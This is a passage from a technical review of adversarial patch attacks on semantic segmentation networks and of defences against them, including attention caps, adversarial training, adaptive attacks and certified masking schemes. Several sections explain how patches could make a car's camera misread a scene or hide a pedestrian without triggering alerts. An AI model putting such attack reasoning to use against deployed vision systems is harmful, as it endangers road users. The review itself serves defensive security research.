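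These results don't support the paper's premise that transformers are the more vulnerable family, but they can't reliably rank the two families either. SegFormer lost the least of the six models, both in points and as a share of its clean score, although it was one of the two models the attackers had optimised against. But the comparison was not like for like, because Aggarwal and colleagues had limited computing resources and shrank SegFormer's input to 75% of its width and height, which blurs a fine pattern and lowers the model's clean score. The PIDNet scores, in contrast, are unusually high. The small version scored 87.0% here, well above the 78.6% its developers report on the Cityscapes test images. Weights trained partly on the validation images would explain the difference.

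Transfer to an unfamiliar transformer is also untested, because all four unseen networks are convolutional and SegFormer supplied the gradients throughout. A test on Segmenter or a Swin model would address this. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their patch as conceptually deployable, but they leave physical trials and changes of weather and light to future work.

### Modest drops and near-total relabelling

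The 6.6-point loss in mIoU is hard to compare with the image-specific attack that cut SegFormer's pixel accuracy from 82.1% to 7.6%, because the measures and test conditions differ. The image-specific patch covered 8.6% of an ADE20K image, while the other patch covered 1.9% of a street scene. The image-specific attacker also had the exact image and prescribed a wrong label for every pixel. Yuan and colleagues dropped the universality requirement even for IPatch, which was designed as a universal attack.

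Patch size accounts for only part of the difference. When Aggarwal and colleagues enlarged their patch to 7.6% of the image, SegFormer's mIoU fell only to 59.9%.

Rossolini and colleagues give a cleaner measure of how much effectiveness patches lose by being universal, because they tried the same targeted attacks with both image-specific and universal patches. They used two patches at once and aimed to make one class disappear, either by relabelling road as sidewalk or by giving sidewalks and pedestrians the label of the nearest other object. The table shows the attacked class's IoU in per cent before and after the attack, first for image-specific patches and then for universal ones.

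| Class attacked | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 96→81; 98→94 | 96→7; 98→37 | 97→0; 98→12 |
| Sidewalk | 77→12; 84→71 | 78→47; 85→83 | 84→8; 90→52 |
| Pedestrian | 48→19; 76→73 | 56→30; 85→70 | 65→26; 89→88 |

The universal patch did less damage in all nine cases, but how much less depended on the class. Road lies in much the same place in every street scene, and a universal patch could still erase most of it from DDRNet's output. Pedestrians appear anywhere and in any number, and on DDRNet the image-specific patches lowered their score by 39 points, while the universal patch lowered it by one. The starting values differ because the image-specific figures are averages over 100 separate attacks, so small differences between the columns mean little.

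The closest comparison for SegFormer is between three untargeted attacks on Cityscapes. Yuan and colleagues' 100 × 100 pixel patch lowered mIoU by 55 points. Shekhar and colleagues' universal patch lowered it by 36 points, and Aggarwal and colleagues' universal patch, which is the same size, lowered it by 6.6. Aggarwal and colleagues' patch lowered mIoU by only about one point when it was at the centre of the image, where Shekhar and colleagues had placed theirs.

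So universality across images can't be the main reason for OmniPatch's small effect on SegFormer. The reason might be the compromise with PIDNet-S, the random rotation and scaling of the patch, the shrunken input, the weights in the first stage, or a shorter optimisation. The paper gives only final scores. Scores from the end of the tenth epoch, when the patch had been optimised on SegFormer alone, would help separate the effect of the compromise from the other possible causes.

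## Changes to attention and training that reduce the damage

Most of the transformers attacked so far had ordinary training on clean images and no limit on how much attention one token could receive. Developers can change both without abandoning the transformer architecture. If those changes made patches harmless, the weakness would come from training and unbounded attention rather than from the architecture itself. In experiments on label maps, each change reduces the damage, but a patch can still flip a large share of the labels outside it.

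### A ceiling on each attention weight

Yuan and colleagues limited the attention that any single token can receive. Their Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM) first squeezes each raw score $A=q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ into a fixed range:

$$A'=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\right)L,\qquad L=\ln\left((N-1)\,\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is the ceiling. The fraction $A/(1+|A|)$ stays between −1 and 1 for any score, so $A'$ stays between 0 and $L$. The softmax then turns these new scores into weights as usual. Yuan and colleagues tried five ceilings from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.3. With 1,024 tokens, that makes $L$ about 6.08, and raw scores of −9, 0 and 9 become 0.30, 3.04 and 5.78.

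The proof that no weight exceeds $T$ is short. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls as any other token's score rises. It is therefore largest when its own score is $L$ and all the others are 0:

$$a\le\frac{e^L}{e^L+(N-1)}=\frac{(N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}}{(N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}+(N-1)}=T$$

This holds for every image and every patch, but it is a guarantee about one attention weight and implies nothing definite about the labels.

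The limit in practice can be much lower than 30%. Ordinary attention depends only on the differences between scores, but RAM also depends on their absolute level. If all the clean tokens have a raw score of 0, a single patch token can get at most 2.0% of the attention. With a raw score of 7, it gets only 1.4%, compared with 52% in ordinary attention. If the clean tokens have raw scores of −9, the maximum rises to 24%. Yuan and colleagues don't report the range of scores in their trained models, so the actual limit is unknown.

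RAM's second component, random attention dropout, sets each attention weight to zero with a probability of 0.5. Networks normally use dropout only during training. RAM keeps it on at test time, which is meant to sometimes stop distant tokens from attending to the patch.

### Less control for the attacker, but many wrong labels

The table gives percentage results on ADE20K without and with RAM. The attack is DAG with a 150 × 150 patch. A good defence lowers the target mIoU and raises the pixel accuracy.

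| Model | Clean mIoU | Target mIoU, Permute | Pixel accuracy, Permute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 48.25 → 48.30 | 49.32 → 33.72 | 7.57 → 13.94 |
| Segmenter/ViT | 49.66 → 49.11 | 70.41 → 53.76 | n/a |
| UPerNet/DeiT | 45.37 → 44.65 | 79.16 → 51.70 | n/a |
| Non-local/ResNet-50 | 42.06 → 42.04 | 40.42 → 14.59 | 9.10 → 25.57 |
| SeMask/Swin | 49.35 → 48.64 | 30.60 → 18.30 | 34.53 → 45.12 |
| UPerNet/Swin | 47.56 → 46.81 | 22.75 → 14.31 | 41.60 → 49.48 |

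RAM lowers clean mIoU by less than one point on every model, a small loss for the protection it provides. On Cityscapes, it cuts the attacker's Permute score on SegFormer from 87.06% to 46.58%.

With RAM, SegFormer labels 82.22% of pixels correctly on clean images but only 13.94% under attack. The attacker loses much of the control over which wrong labels appear, but most labels are still wrong. RAM therefore gives SegFormer little protection against an attacker who only wants a car's camera system to fail.

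The untargeted test on Cityscapes, with a 100 × 100 patch, gives a similar result. RAM raises SegFormer's mIoU under attack from 23.62% to 32.67%, but the model with RAM scores 78.03% on clean images. The patch therefore still lowers its mIoU by 45 points, compared with 55 without RAM.

These results give a rough estimate of how much of the weakness comes from unbounded attention. If it were the whole cause, RAM should lower a model's score to that of a similar model without attention. UPerNet scores 5.86% with a ConvNeXt encoder and 79.16% with DeiT, and RAM closes 37% of that gap. For the non-local network, measured against FCN, it closes 77%. The non-local network has a single attention block, whereas the patch's influence can spread further at every layer of DeiT. The encoders also differ in other ways, so these percentages are only indicative. They measure targeted control rather than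 the number of wrong labels.

Two older defences for classifiers did worse. Gu and colleagues' method divides the attention scores by a constant. A patch then needs a larger lead in score to capture the same share of attention, but a patch with a large enough lead can still capture it. When Yuan and colleagues adapted the method to UPerNet/DeiT, the attacker's score fell only to 75.09%. Mao and colleagues' method multiplies the attention matrix by learned parameters, and with it the attacker's score rose slightly, to 80.29%. On SegFormer, both methods left fewer correct labels than no defence.

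### A patch that covers many tokens

The proof limits one token, but a patch usually covers several. For $k$ patch tokens at the maximum score and all the others at the minimum, with $e^L=1023\times0.3/0.7\approx438.4$, the patch's combined share for $k=10$ is

$$\frac{k\,e^L}{k\,e^L+(N-k)}=\frac{10\times438.4}{10\times438.4+1014}\approx0.81$$

Ten tokens can thus take 81% of the attention without any of them exceeding 30%. A 150 × 150 patch in the corner of a 512 × 512 image touches 100 of Segmenter's tokens, which can together take 98%. If the clean tokens have raw scores of 0, the shares fall to 17% for ten tokens and 69% for 100, so a large patch can still dominate the average.

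The results for different patch sizes fit this calculation. On SegFormer, RAM lowers the attacker's Permute score by 57% for a 100-pixel patch, 41% for 125 pixels, 32% for 150 and 23% for 175. But a larger patch would probably weaken any defence, so the trend doesn't prove that the number of tokens causes the decline. Capping the combined weight of each neighbourhood of tokens would address the problem more directly, although it would also limit the attention given to large real objects.

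Dropout has the same problem with large patches. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the chance that a token drops all ten patch tokens in one attention step is $0.5^{10}$, or one in 1,024. Most software also doubles the surviving weights at this rate to keep the average constant. If Yuan and colleagues kept that rule, dropout doesn't lower the patch's expected share, and it can raise a weight from 0.3 to 0.6 after the ceiling has been applied.

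This may be why dropout contributes so little. On SegFormer under Permute, the ceiling alone lowers the attacker's score from 49.32% to 34.11%, dropout alone lowers it to 46.77%, and the two together lower it to 33.72%. The extra 0.4-point drop from combining them could be chance, since dropout makes every run slightly different.

In a further test, Yuan and colleagues applied dropout before the ceiling. The attacker's score was 45.61%, even though the final weights stayed within the ceiling, so the ceiling isn't sufficient by itself. How the model trains around the altered scores must also matter, and the proof doesn't cover that.

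### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training leaves the architecture alone and changes the images that the model learns from. For patches, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{p,\,l}\;L\big(f_\theta(A(x,p,l)),\,y\big)$$

In each step of adversarial training, an attack searches for a patch that harms the current model, and the model then trains on the result. Finding the most harmful patch every time would protect the model well on the training images, but nobody can compute that patch exactly. Even a ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes before each model update, and the attacks in the final test run for 400 steps. The patch can also appear anywhere in the image, which *IPG* (2025), a study of patch training for object detectors, names as a main difficulty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that developers must repeat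 the training for each threat model.

Yuan and colleagues adversarially trained a SegFormer with ten-step PGD and found that RAM did better under almost all of their ten attacks. Under the strongest attack, the AutoAttack adaptation, the attacker's Permute score was 58.43% on the ordinary SegFormer, 45.87% after adversarial training and 39.14% with RAM.

They also tested DDC-AT, a more elaborate method that Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020). The table shows mIoU against the true labels on Cityscapes, first on clean images and then under the untargeted patch attack.

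| Model | Ordinary | DDC-AT | RAM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 78.56 / 23.62 | 76.86 / 32.88 | 78.03 / 32.67 | 77.74 / 33.52 |
| Non-local | 76.12 / 25.49 | 75.21 / 34.78 | 75.91 / 35.56 | 75.37 / 37.81 |
| SeMask/Swin | 79.10 / 37.81 | 77.10 / 49.69 | 78.09 / 50.97 | 77.65 / 52.43 |
| UPerNet/Swin | 78.91 / 35.62 | 76.28 / 48.16 | 77.78 / 48.31 | 77.46 / 50.97 |

DDC-AT and RAM protect the models about equally well, each adding 9 to 13 points under attack when used alone, but DDC-AT takes roughly three times as long to train. Adding DDC-AT to RAM brings only another 1 to 3 points, so the two seem to prevent largely the same damage.

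The DDC-AT column is hard to trust. Xu, Zhao and Jia reported that DDC-AT made models more robust to whole-image attacks such as BIM, an iterated form of the Fast Gradient Sign Method, but stronger attacks later reduced its score to almost nothing. On PASCAL VOC, with changes of at most 2/255 per colour value, a DDC-AT model labelled 7.1% of the pixels correctly under CosPGD and 0.2% under the ensemble of Croce and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues used only DAG in the patch comparison on Cityscapes, so RAM's gain there could also shrink under a stronger attack.

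DDC-AT's clean scores in the table are less than 3 points below those of the ordinary models. Halmosi and colleagues argue that this small drop is another warning sign, because robust image classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images. Their own segmentation results fit this pattern. When they trained a PSPNet for Cityscapes only on attacked images, it classified 69.84% of pixels correctly under whole-image attack, but its clean mIoU was 31.19%, compared with 66.28% after ordinary training.

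Croce and colleagues cut the time needed to train against whole-image attacks by up to a factor of six by starting from an encoder already trained to resist attacks on ImageNet classification. On PASCAL VOC, their UPerNet with a ConvNeXt encoder labelled 71.7% of pixels correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, while the ordinary version managed only 4.9% at 1/255. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

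Training makes a large difference to how well a single architecture withstands small changes to every pixel, but whether it helps as much against patches is unknown. Croce and colleagues also trained a Segmenter this way, and running the Permute attack on it would help answer the question. The training may not protect against patches, because a patch value can vary over a range about 16 times as wide as the one used in that training.

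### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Under the white-box threat model, an adaptive attack is the only fair test of a defence. Yuan and colleagues built two such attacks by adding a term to DAG's loss. MaxVarDAG increases the variance of the attention matrix, and MaxAttnDAG increases the attention the patch receives.

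On SegFormer with RAM, the two adaptive attacks reached Permute scores of 30.84% and 31.15%, while plain DAG reached 33.72%. On UPerNet/DeiT, they fell short of plain DAG by 13 to 15 points. An adaptive attack of this form should never do worse than DAG, since setting the weight of the added term to zero gives DAG back. The shortfall therefore suggests that Yuan and colleagues had not tuned the weight or the step size well enough for the attacks to reach full strength. Both attacks were also weaker than DAG under Permute without RAM, so the problem isn't specific to this defence.

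RAM may also hide useful gradients. The derivative of $A'$ with respect to the raw score is $L/(2(1+|A|)^2)$. With 1,024 tokens, it is 3.04 at a score of 0 but only 0.03 at a score of 9, so a gradient attack gets little guidance once the scores are high. Both adaptive attacks act on the final attention weights, so their gradients pass through this flat region. An attacker could avoid this problem by using the exact formula in the forward pass and a linear approximation in the backward pass.

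Attention-Fool offers some evidence in RAM's favour because its loss acts on the raw attention scores, before RAM compresses them. If flattened gradients were hiding a serious weakness, this attack might have exposed it. On the defended SegFormer, the Permute score was 34.12% under Attention-Fool and 36.10% under IPatch, which is the same attack without the attention term. On the defended UPerNet/DeiT, the scores were 57.03% and 54.65%. Neither Attention-Fool result is close to the undefended score, but one untuned attack can't rule out such a weakness.

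Random dropout calls for a different adjustment. Each forward pass draws a new mask $m$, so a gradient from one pass describes a version of the network that will almost certainly never run again. A patch may exploit tokens that happened to survive in that pass and fail on the next one. The attacker should maximise the average loss over masks and estimate its gradient from $K$ draws:

$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_m\,L(f_m)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_p\,L(f_{m_k})$$

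Averaging the gradient over several of the model's random masks is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), with the masks in place of changes in size or angle. Using ten masks per step takes ten times as much computation and reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about three. Momentum and short steps also average over successive masks, but less thoroughly. The evaluation needs several draws as well, because chance could favor either the attack or the defense in a single pass.

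Yuan and colleagues included an EOT attack, which reached 31.28% on the defended SegFormer. They describe it as averaging over transformations such as rotation, translation and noise, but don't mention dropout masks. Properly averaging over masks would probably change their results only slightly. If the masks had seriously disrupted the attacks, they should have weakened those with long steps most. IPatch uses the same loss as PGD and longer steps, yet PGD leads it by about 1.5 points with or without RAM. Dropout also adds little to the ceiling, which suggests the same conclusion.

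For now, the best estimate of RAM's strength comes from the AutoAttack adaptation, with Permute scores of 39.14% on SegFormer and 60.37% on UPerNet/DeiT. These scores are lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve. Moving DAG's patch to the centre of the image raised its score on the defended SegFormer to 38.41%, but Yuan and colleagues report no test of the AutoAttack adaptation with a central patch.

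Defences for object detectors can look much weaker when tested against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that such attacks substantially bypass existing defences, and that SAC fails easily while PAD remains largely unaffected. In *SpaNN* (2025), an attack designed to evade one patch detector also evaded several others. It reduced the detection rates of two of them, Jedi and Themis, to well below the figures in their original papers, although it was not optimised against either.

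### Other defences from 2025 and 2026

Several recent defences have been tested on segmentation but provide little evidence about patch attacks. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained networks on images with altered textures. Under an untargeted Fast Gradient Sign attack, the SegFormers kept about 80% of their Cityscapes accuracy, almost regardless of the attack's strength.

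That flat curve is a reason for caution. A larger limit still allows every image that a smaller one does, so a good attack should do more damage as the limit grows, until there is little left to damage. Fast Gradient Sign takes a single step, which may overshoot when the limit is large.

*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds extra tokens to the input of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, and reports much better segmentation of attacked ADE20K images. The attacks it tests are computed without these tokens because the defence assumes that they remain secret. A white-box attacker would know the tokens and could include them when computing gradients.

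Two further patch defences exist only for classifiers. One, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, looks for tokens whose statistics differ from those of clean images and scrambles them with randomly chosen transformations. With a 40 × 40 patch, it raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8%, and they report that their own adaptive attack lowered accuracy by at most 15%. However, their tables need checking, because one top-5 accuracy is 100.3% and the results for one attack with two, three and four patches are identical to those for another attack with a single patch at three sizes.

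*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) smooths the image with an adaptive median filter and combines the classifier's predictions for many partial views. The paper reports 46.3% robust accuracy against four patches that each cover 1% of the image, but it reports no test against an adaptive attack.

Neither group tested segmentation models, and good results on classifiers may not carry over to them. A classifier can lose a few tokens and still work if the rest identify the main object, but a segmentation model must label every position, including those the defence has scrambled. A median filter can also erase poles and other thin objects that a classifier doesn't need. Chattopadhyay and colleagues scramble at most eight tokens, which would leave most of a 150 × 150 patch intact.

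## Guarantees against every patch of a given size

A certified defence has a proof that covers every patch the threat model allows, including untested ones. Without such a proof, a defence that withstands every attack it is tested against may still fail against a new one.

Yatsura and colleagues define two such guarantees, each for one pixel at a time. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all permitted patches and locations. *Certified recovery* means that no permitted patch can change the pixel's label. If $h$ is the defended model,

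$$h(A(x,p,l))_{ij}=h(x)_{ij}\quad\text{for all }(p,l)\in\mathcal{P}$$

*Certified detection* means that the label may change, but not unnoticed. Alongside the ordinary label map $f(x)$, the defence computes a verification map $v(x)$, which is 0 where it raises an alert and 1 elsewhere. If $v(x)_{ij}=1$ on the clean image, then for every permitted patch

$$v(A(x,p,l))_{ij}=1\;\Rightarrow\;f(A(x,p,l))_{ij}=f(x)_{ij}$$

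The attacker can't change the label without triggering an alert. This is the weaker guarantee, because an alert doesn't give the right label. An attacker who just wants to stop a car might only need to trigger alerts.

### Mask, inpaint, segment, compare

The method of Yatsura and colleagues, Demasked Smoothing, provides either guarantee for any existing segmentation model without retraining it:

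1. Make $K$ copies of the image and mask a different part of each. The layout of the masks depends only on the sizes of the image and the patch.
2. Fill in the masked parts with an inpainting model, which guesses the missing content from the visible pixels.
3. Run the segmentation model on each filled-in copy, which gives $K$ label maps.
4. For recovery, give each pixel the label that most of the $K$ maps assign to it, and certify the pixel if all of them agree. For detection, keep the label map of the unmasked image, and certify a pixel if all $K$ maps agree with it.

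*PatchCleanser*, a certified defence for classifiers, also masks images but needs no inpainting, because a classifier gives only one label per image. A segmentation model has to label the masked pixels too. When Yatsura and colleagues left the masks black in a test of Swin on 200 ADE20K images, the model treated the black areas as objects, and the share of pixels that detection certified as correct fell from 62.89% with inpainting to 21.19%.

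Both proofs rely on the fact that if a mask hides the whole patch, the masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean image. The inpainting model then fills it in identically, and the segmentation model produces the same label map, regardless of its attention range. This requires both models to be deterministic, so the random attention dropout described earlier would break the argument unless the defender fixed the random choices.

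### Recovery by unanimous vote

For recovery, the defender divides the image into vertical columns as wide as the patch and assigns them in turn to five copies of the image. The first copy shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows only columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the other three follow the same pattern. On a 512 × 512 image, a patch covering 0.5% of the area is about 36 pixels wide, so there are 15 columns and each copy shows three.

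A patch as wide as a column can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and these are visible in different copies. It can therefore affect at most two of the five copies. If the model labels a pixel "building" in all five copies of the clean image, it still does so in at least three, a majority, after any such patch is added.

In general, let $T$ be the largest number of copies that one patch can affect. If all $K$ copies agree on the clean image, at least $K-T$ keep their label. The attacker can move at most $T$ votes to another class, so the original label wins whenever $K-T>T$, or

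$$K\ge 2T+1$$

Column masks have $T=2$ and need $K=5$ copies of the image. Yatsura and colleagues also tried layouts of small blocks with $T=3$ and $T=4$, which need seven and nine copies. The block layouts spread the visible parts more evenly, but each copy shows less of the image, and the column masks certified more pixels. Yatsura and colleagues attribute the columns' advantage to the horizon in most pictures, since a vertical strip includes sky, buildings and ground.

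### Detection by hiding the patch

Detection needs only one copy in which a mask hides the entire patch. Suppose the image is 512 pixels wide and the patch 51. With masks 51 pixels wide, the defender would need one for each of the 462 possible horizontal positions. Wider masks reduce that number. If each mask is 102 pixels wide, the next one can start 52 pixels further along:

| Mask | Columns it hides | Patches it hides completely start at |
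|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–102 | 1–52 |
| 2 | 53–154 | 53–104 |
| 3 | 105–206 | 105–156 |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | 417–512 | 417–462 |

A patch that starts at column 52 ends at column 102, just inside the first mask, and one that starts at column 53 lies inside the second. Nine masks cover every position. For a patch of width $W'$ and masks of width $W''$, the largest safe stride is $W''-W'+1$. The drawback of using fewer copies is that each full mask hides a fifth of the picture instead of a tenth.

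Suppose the verification map raises no alert at some pixel on the clean image, so all nine copies agree with the ordinary label, say "building". When the attacker adds a patch, one of the masks hides it, so that copy still gives "building". If the patch has changed the ordinary label to "wall", the label disagrees with this copy and the map raises an alert. So if the map raises no alert at the pixel, its ordinary label is still "building".

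### Certified pixels on ADE20K

The table shows results for column masks, in per cent. BEiT-B is a transformer, and PSPNet is the convolutional network from earlier comparisons. "Certified" is the percentage of predictions that are both certified and correct, averaged over the images.

| Model | Clean mIoU, ordinary output | Certified, detection of a 1% patch | False alerts | Clean mIoU with recovery | Certified, recovery from a 0.5% patch |
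|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B | 53.08 | 63.55 | 20.04 | 24.92 | 46.22 |
| Swin | 48.13 | 61.44 | 20.31 | 22.43 | 46.14 |
| PSPNet | 44.39 | 60.57 | 20.08 | 19.17 | 44.90 |

Detection leaves the model's output unchanged, so clean mIoU stays the same. Recovery replaces the output with the vote, which cuts clean mIoU by more than half on all three models. Each copy shows only about a fifth of the picture, and the inpainting model has to fill in the rest. A system that used recovery would segment ordinary scenes much less accurately in order to protect against a rare attack.

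The transformers do about as well as PSPNet, although attention made models much easier to attack in earlier experiments. This is less surprising given the proofs, because the guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the label map of every copy in which the patch is visible.

Yatsura and colleagues describe the false alert ratio as a fraction of the correctly labelled pixels, but their numbers fit a share of all pixels. For BEiT-B, certified pixels and false alerts add up to 83.59% with column masks and 83.58% with row masks. The two sums should match if they are shares of all pixels, because each would then equal the model's clean pixel accuracy. On that reading, the map flags about 24% of the pixels that the model labels correctly. The ratio also leaves out alerts on mislabelled pixels, so the map could flag up to 36% of a clean image. An alert at one pixel is therefore poor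 evidence of an attack, and an operator would need another rule for deciding when to act.

A useless model can also have a high certified share. A model that always labels every pixel "wall" would be perfectly robust, and it would be right wherever there is a wall. Yatsura and colleagues got a similar result when they adapted an older classifier defence, which shows the model only narrow strips of the image. It certified 28.01% of pixels as correct, but its mIoU was only 0.42% because the model mostly labelled the black areas as wall.

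They therefore also report certified mean recall, which is the share of each class's true pixels that the method certifies as correct, averaged over the classes. For BEiT-B it is 32.55% with detection and only 12.98% with recovery. For the 19 classes that fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in, such as sky and building, it is 57.33% with detection and 41.26% with recovery.

### The attacked Swin image

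Yatsura and colleagues ran both versions on the image in which a patch on a car's rear window had made Swin mislabel much of the scene. On the attacked image, the recovery version's vote still correctly labelled the parts of the building and road that it had certified on the clean image. The detection version raised no alert over most of the building on the clean image but raised alerts there once the patch was added.

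The theorem already covers the certified pixels, so for them the test is only an illustration. For the uncertified pixels, the test is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker optimised the patch against the undefended Swin. An attacker targeting the vote itself would compute gradients through the masks, the inpainting model and all five label maps.

### Pixels without a certificate

The method may fail to certify a pixel even when no attack on it exists. Suppose four copies label a pixel "road" and one labels it "sidewalk". If the attacker can change two of the "road" votes to "sidewalk", the label flips by three votes to two, so the method can't certify the pixel. But an actual attack would have to affect two of those four copies and make both of them output "sidewalk". This is harder when the patch straddles two columns, because each affected copy shows only part of it.

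The detection theorem, however, covers only pixels that raise no alert on the clean image. Suppose a pixel's ordinary label on the clean image is "pedestrian", but its label in every masked copy is "road", perhaps because the masks hide most of the pedestrian. This disagreement raises an alert, and the pixel gets no certificate. An attacker who changes the ordinary label to "road" without changing the labels in the masked copies can then hide the pedestrian without raising an alert.

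Measurements of another kind of defence show that attacks can fail even where a certificate is missing. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built convolutional networks whose logits change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. If a pixel's two highest logits are $M$ apart, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can flip its label. They ran three attacks on 500 photographs of pets and kept the most damaging result for each image. The networks retained more correct labels than the certificates guaranteed, and the difference grew with the size of the permitted change.

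Massena and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. The certificate assumes logit changes that may be impossible for any real input to produce, and the attacks may have missed the worst input. The true worst case lies between the two curves. For Demasked Smoothing, it would likewise lie between the certified share and the result of a measured attack.

### Small objects and the assumed patch size

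The masks make a traffic sign hard to certify even when the patch doesn't cover it. In the example with nine masks, any patch or object up to 51 pixels wide falls entirely under at least one mask. A sign that small can be certified only if the inpainting model puts a sign back in the right place using only the unmasked part of the image.

Recovery is even harder. An object narrower than the patch touches at most two columns, so at least three of the five copies don't show it. A unanimous vote for "traffic sign" would require the inpainting to add a sign to those copies, whose visible pixels may contain no evidence of one. This probably explains much of the low certified recall when small and large classes are weighted equally.

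The defender also has to know the maximum size of the patch in advance. *PatchCleanser* has the same limitation, which *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) criticises as impractical. In the example above, a patch 60 pixels wide that starts at column 44 ends at column 103. It extends one pixel past the first mask and starts before the second, so neither mask covers it completely. The same happens at nine starting positions for each pair of neighbouring masks, and an attacker who knows the layout can pick one of them.

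Column masks run from the top of the image to the bottom, so only a patch's width determines whether they can hide it. They can hide a patch 51 pixels wide and 512 high, which covers 10% of the image, but the guarantee excludes a 60 × 20 patch, which covers less than 0.5%. "1% patch" therefore doesn't fully describe what the proof covers. Two patches far apart also defeat the detection scheme, since no single column mask hides both.

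In a test of BEiT-B on 200 images, detection remained effective for assumed patch sizes up to 5% of the image, and recovery declined slowly up to 2%. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be inadequate against large patches unless robustness matters more than performance on clean images.

### Inputs that may already contain a patch

The theorems start from a clean image $x$, but a camera may deliver an image $z$ that already contains a patch, and the defender doesn't have the clean version. For recovery, the defender can still obtain a guarantee. The threat model permits pasting the original pixels back over the patch, which would turn $z$ into $x$. So if no permitted patch can change the vote on $z$, the votes on $z$ and $x$ agree.

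An attacker can't forge this certificate but can prevent the defender from obtaining it. With five copies, all must agree, so a patch only has to change the label in one of them. To keep the certificate under attack, the defender needs enough copies to tolerate two patches, the one already present and the hypothetical one in the proof. For $N$ patches the condition becomes $K\ge 2NT+1$, which requires nine copies for two patches with column masks. If all nine agree on the clean image, at least seven still agree after one patch and at least five after a second. Seven matching votes on $z$ are therefore enough to certify the label.

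Yatsura and colleagues tried this only as a toy example, with a patch covering 0.1% of the image. With BEiT-B on ADE20K, 41.96% of pixels were both certified and correct, and the clean mIoU was 19.73%.

The two-patch condition substantially reduces certified accuracy for classifiers too. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied it to a defence for ImageNet classifiers that, like Demasked Smoothing, votes over partial views. With a patch covering 0.5% of the image, certified accuracy fell from 50.9% for clean inputs to 30.5% under the stricter condition. With a patch covering 2%, it fell from 41.2% to 12.1%.

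Detection offers no equivalent guarantee. The absence of an alert on $z$ is reassuring only if the clean image would also have raised no alert there, and the pedestrian example shows how this condition can fail. Even a valid recovery certificate guarantees only that the label is the same as it would be without the patch. Zhou and colleagues warn that the defence may certify a wrong label if the model is wrong on the clean image.

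### A certified defence that seems worse than none

In an appendix table, Yuan and colleagues compare their attention cap, RAM, with a certified defence. The table below gives the pixel accuracy of each defence in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack.

| Model | No defence | "Certified" | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local | 97.18 / 85.12 | 90.30 / 41.96 | 96.87 / 87.96 |
| SegFormer | 97.44 / 86.35 | 92.56 / 43.29 | 97.13 / 88.34 |
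| SeMask/Swin | 97.35 / 87.89 | 90.57 / 47.58 | 96.34 / 90.37 |
| UPerNet/Swin | 96.34 / 87.67 | 88.65 / 46.49 | 95.79 / 89.53 |

Taken at face value, the row for the certified defence shows about half as many correct labels as with no defence. But the paper's text doesn't explain the row, and its reference list has no entry for the row's citation. The caption doesn't clarify the row either, because it repeats another table's caption and describes the numbers as mIoU with the attacker's target.

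The 42% to 48% figures are most likely guaranteed accuracies. They are close to the 45% to 46% that Demasked Smoothing certified for recovery on ADE20K. The lower clean accuracy also suggests recovery, since detection doesn't change the output. In addition, a patch can affect only a minority of the copies that vote, so it would be surprising if an ordinary attack made the vote lose half of its correct labels. This evidence doesn't prove which defence or measure Yuan and colleagues used.

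If the explanation is right, the columns contain different kinds of numbers. SegFormer with the certified defence would keep *at least* 43% of its labels against any permitted patch. SegFormer with RAM kept 88% against the attack that Yuan and colleagues ran, so in the worst case it keeps *at most* 88%. RAM's proof doesn't guarantee that it keeps any labels, so either defence could keep more in the worst case.

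A fair comparison would run adaptive attacks on both defences and report the certified share separately. If the numbers in the row are measured accuracies after all, the comparison is more direct, but readers still need to know how Yuan and colleagues attacked the certified defence.

The table seems to describe Cityscapes, because the same models label only 80% to 83% of pixels correctly on ADE20K. If the attack was the untargeted one that lowered SegFormer's mIoU by 55 points on Cityscapes, the patch flipped only about 11% of the labels outside it. Those errors must have ruined the segmentation of many small classes while leaving most road and sky pixels correctly labeled. RAM restored 2 of the 11 percentage points.

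### Certified defences from 2024 to 2026

Recent work on certifying segmentation models mostly provides guarantees against small changes to the whole image. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts the labels predicted at each pixel. The method abstains where the counts are too close, and its guarantee for the remaining pixels holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares another probabilistic method with this approach on Cityscapes.

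Massena and colleagues' method does not require random copies of the image. Their network certified 81.80% of Cityscapes pixels as correct under changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1, taking about a tenth of a second per image. Demasked Smoothing took roughly 11 GPU-seconds per ADE20K image for recovery and 18 for detection on 2017 hardware, although it can process its copies of each image in parallel.

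These guarantees are of no use against patches because they only cover changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1. A change in a single colour value from 0 to 1 has a length of 1. If a 51 × 51 patch changes each of its 7,803 colour values by 0.5, the length is about 44.

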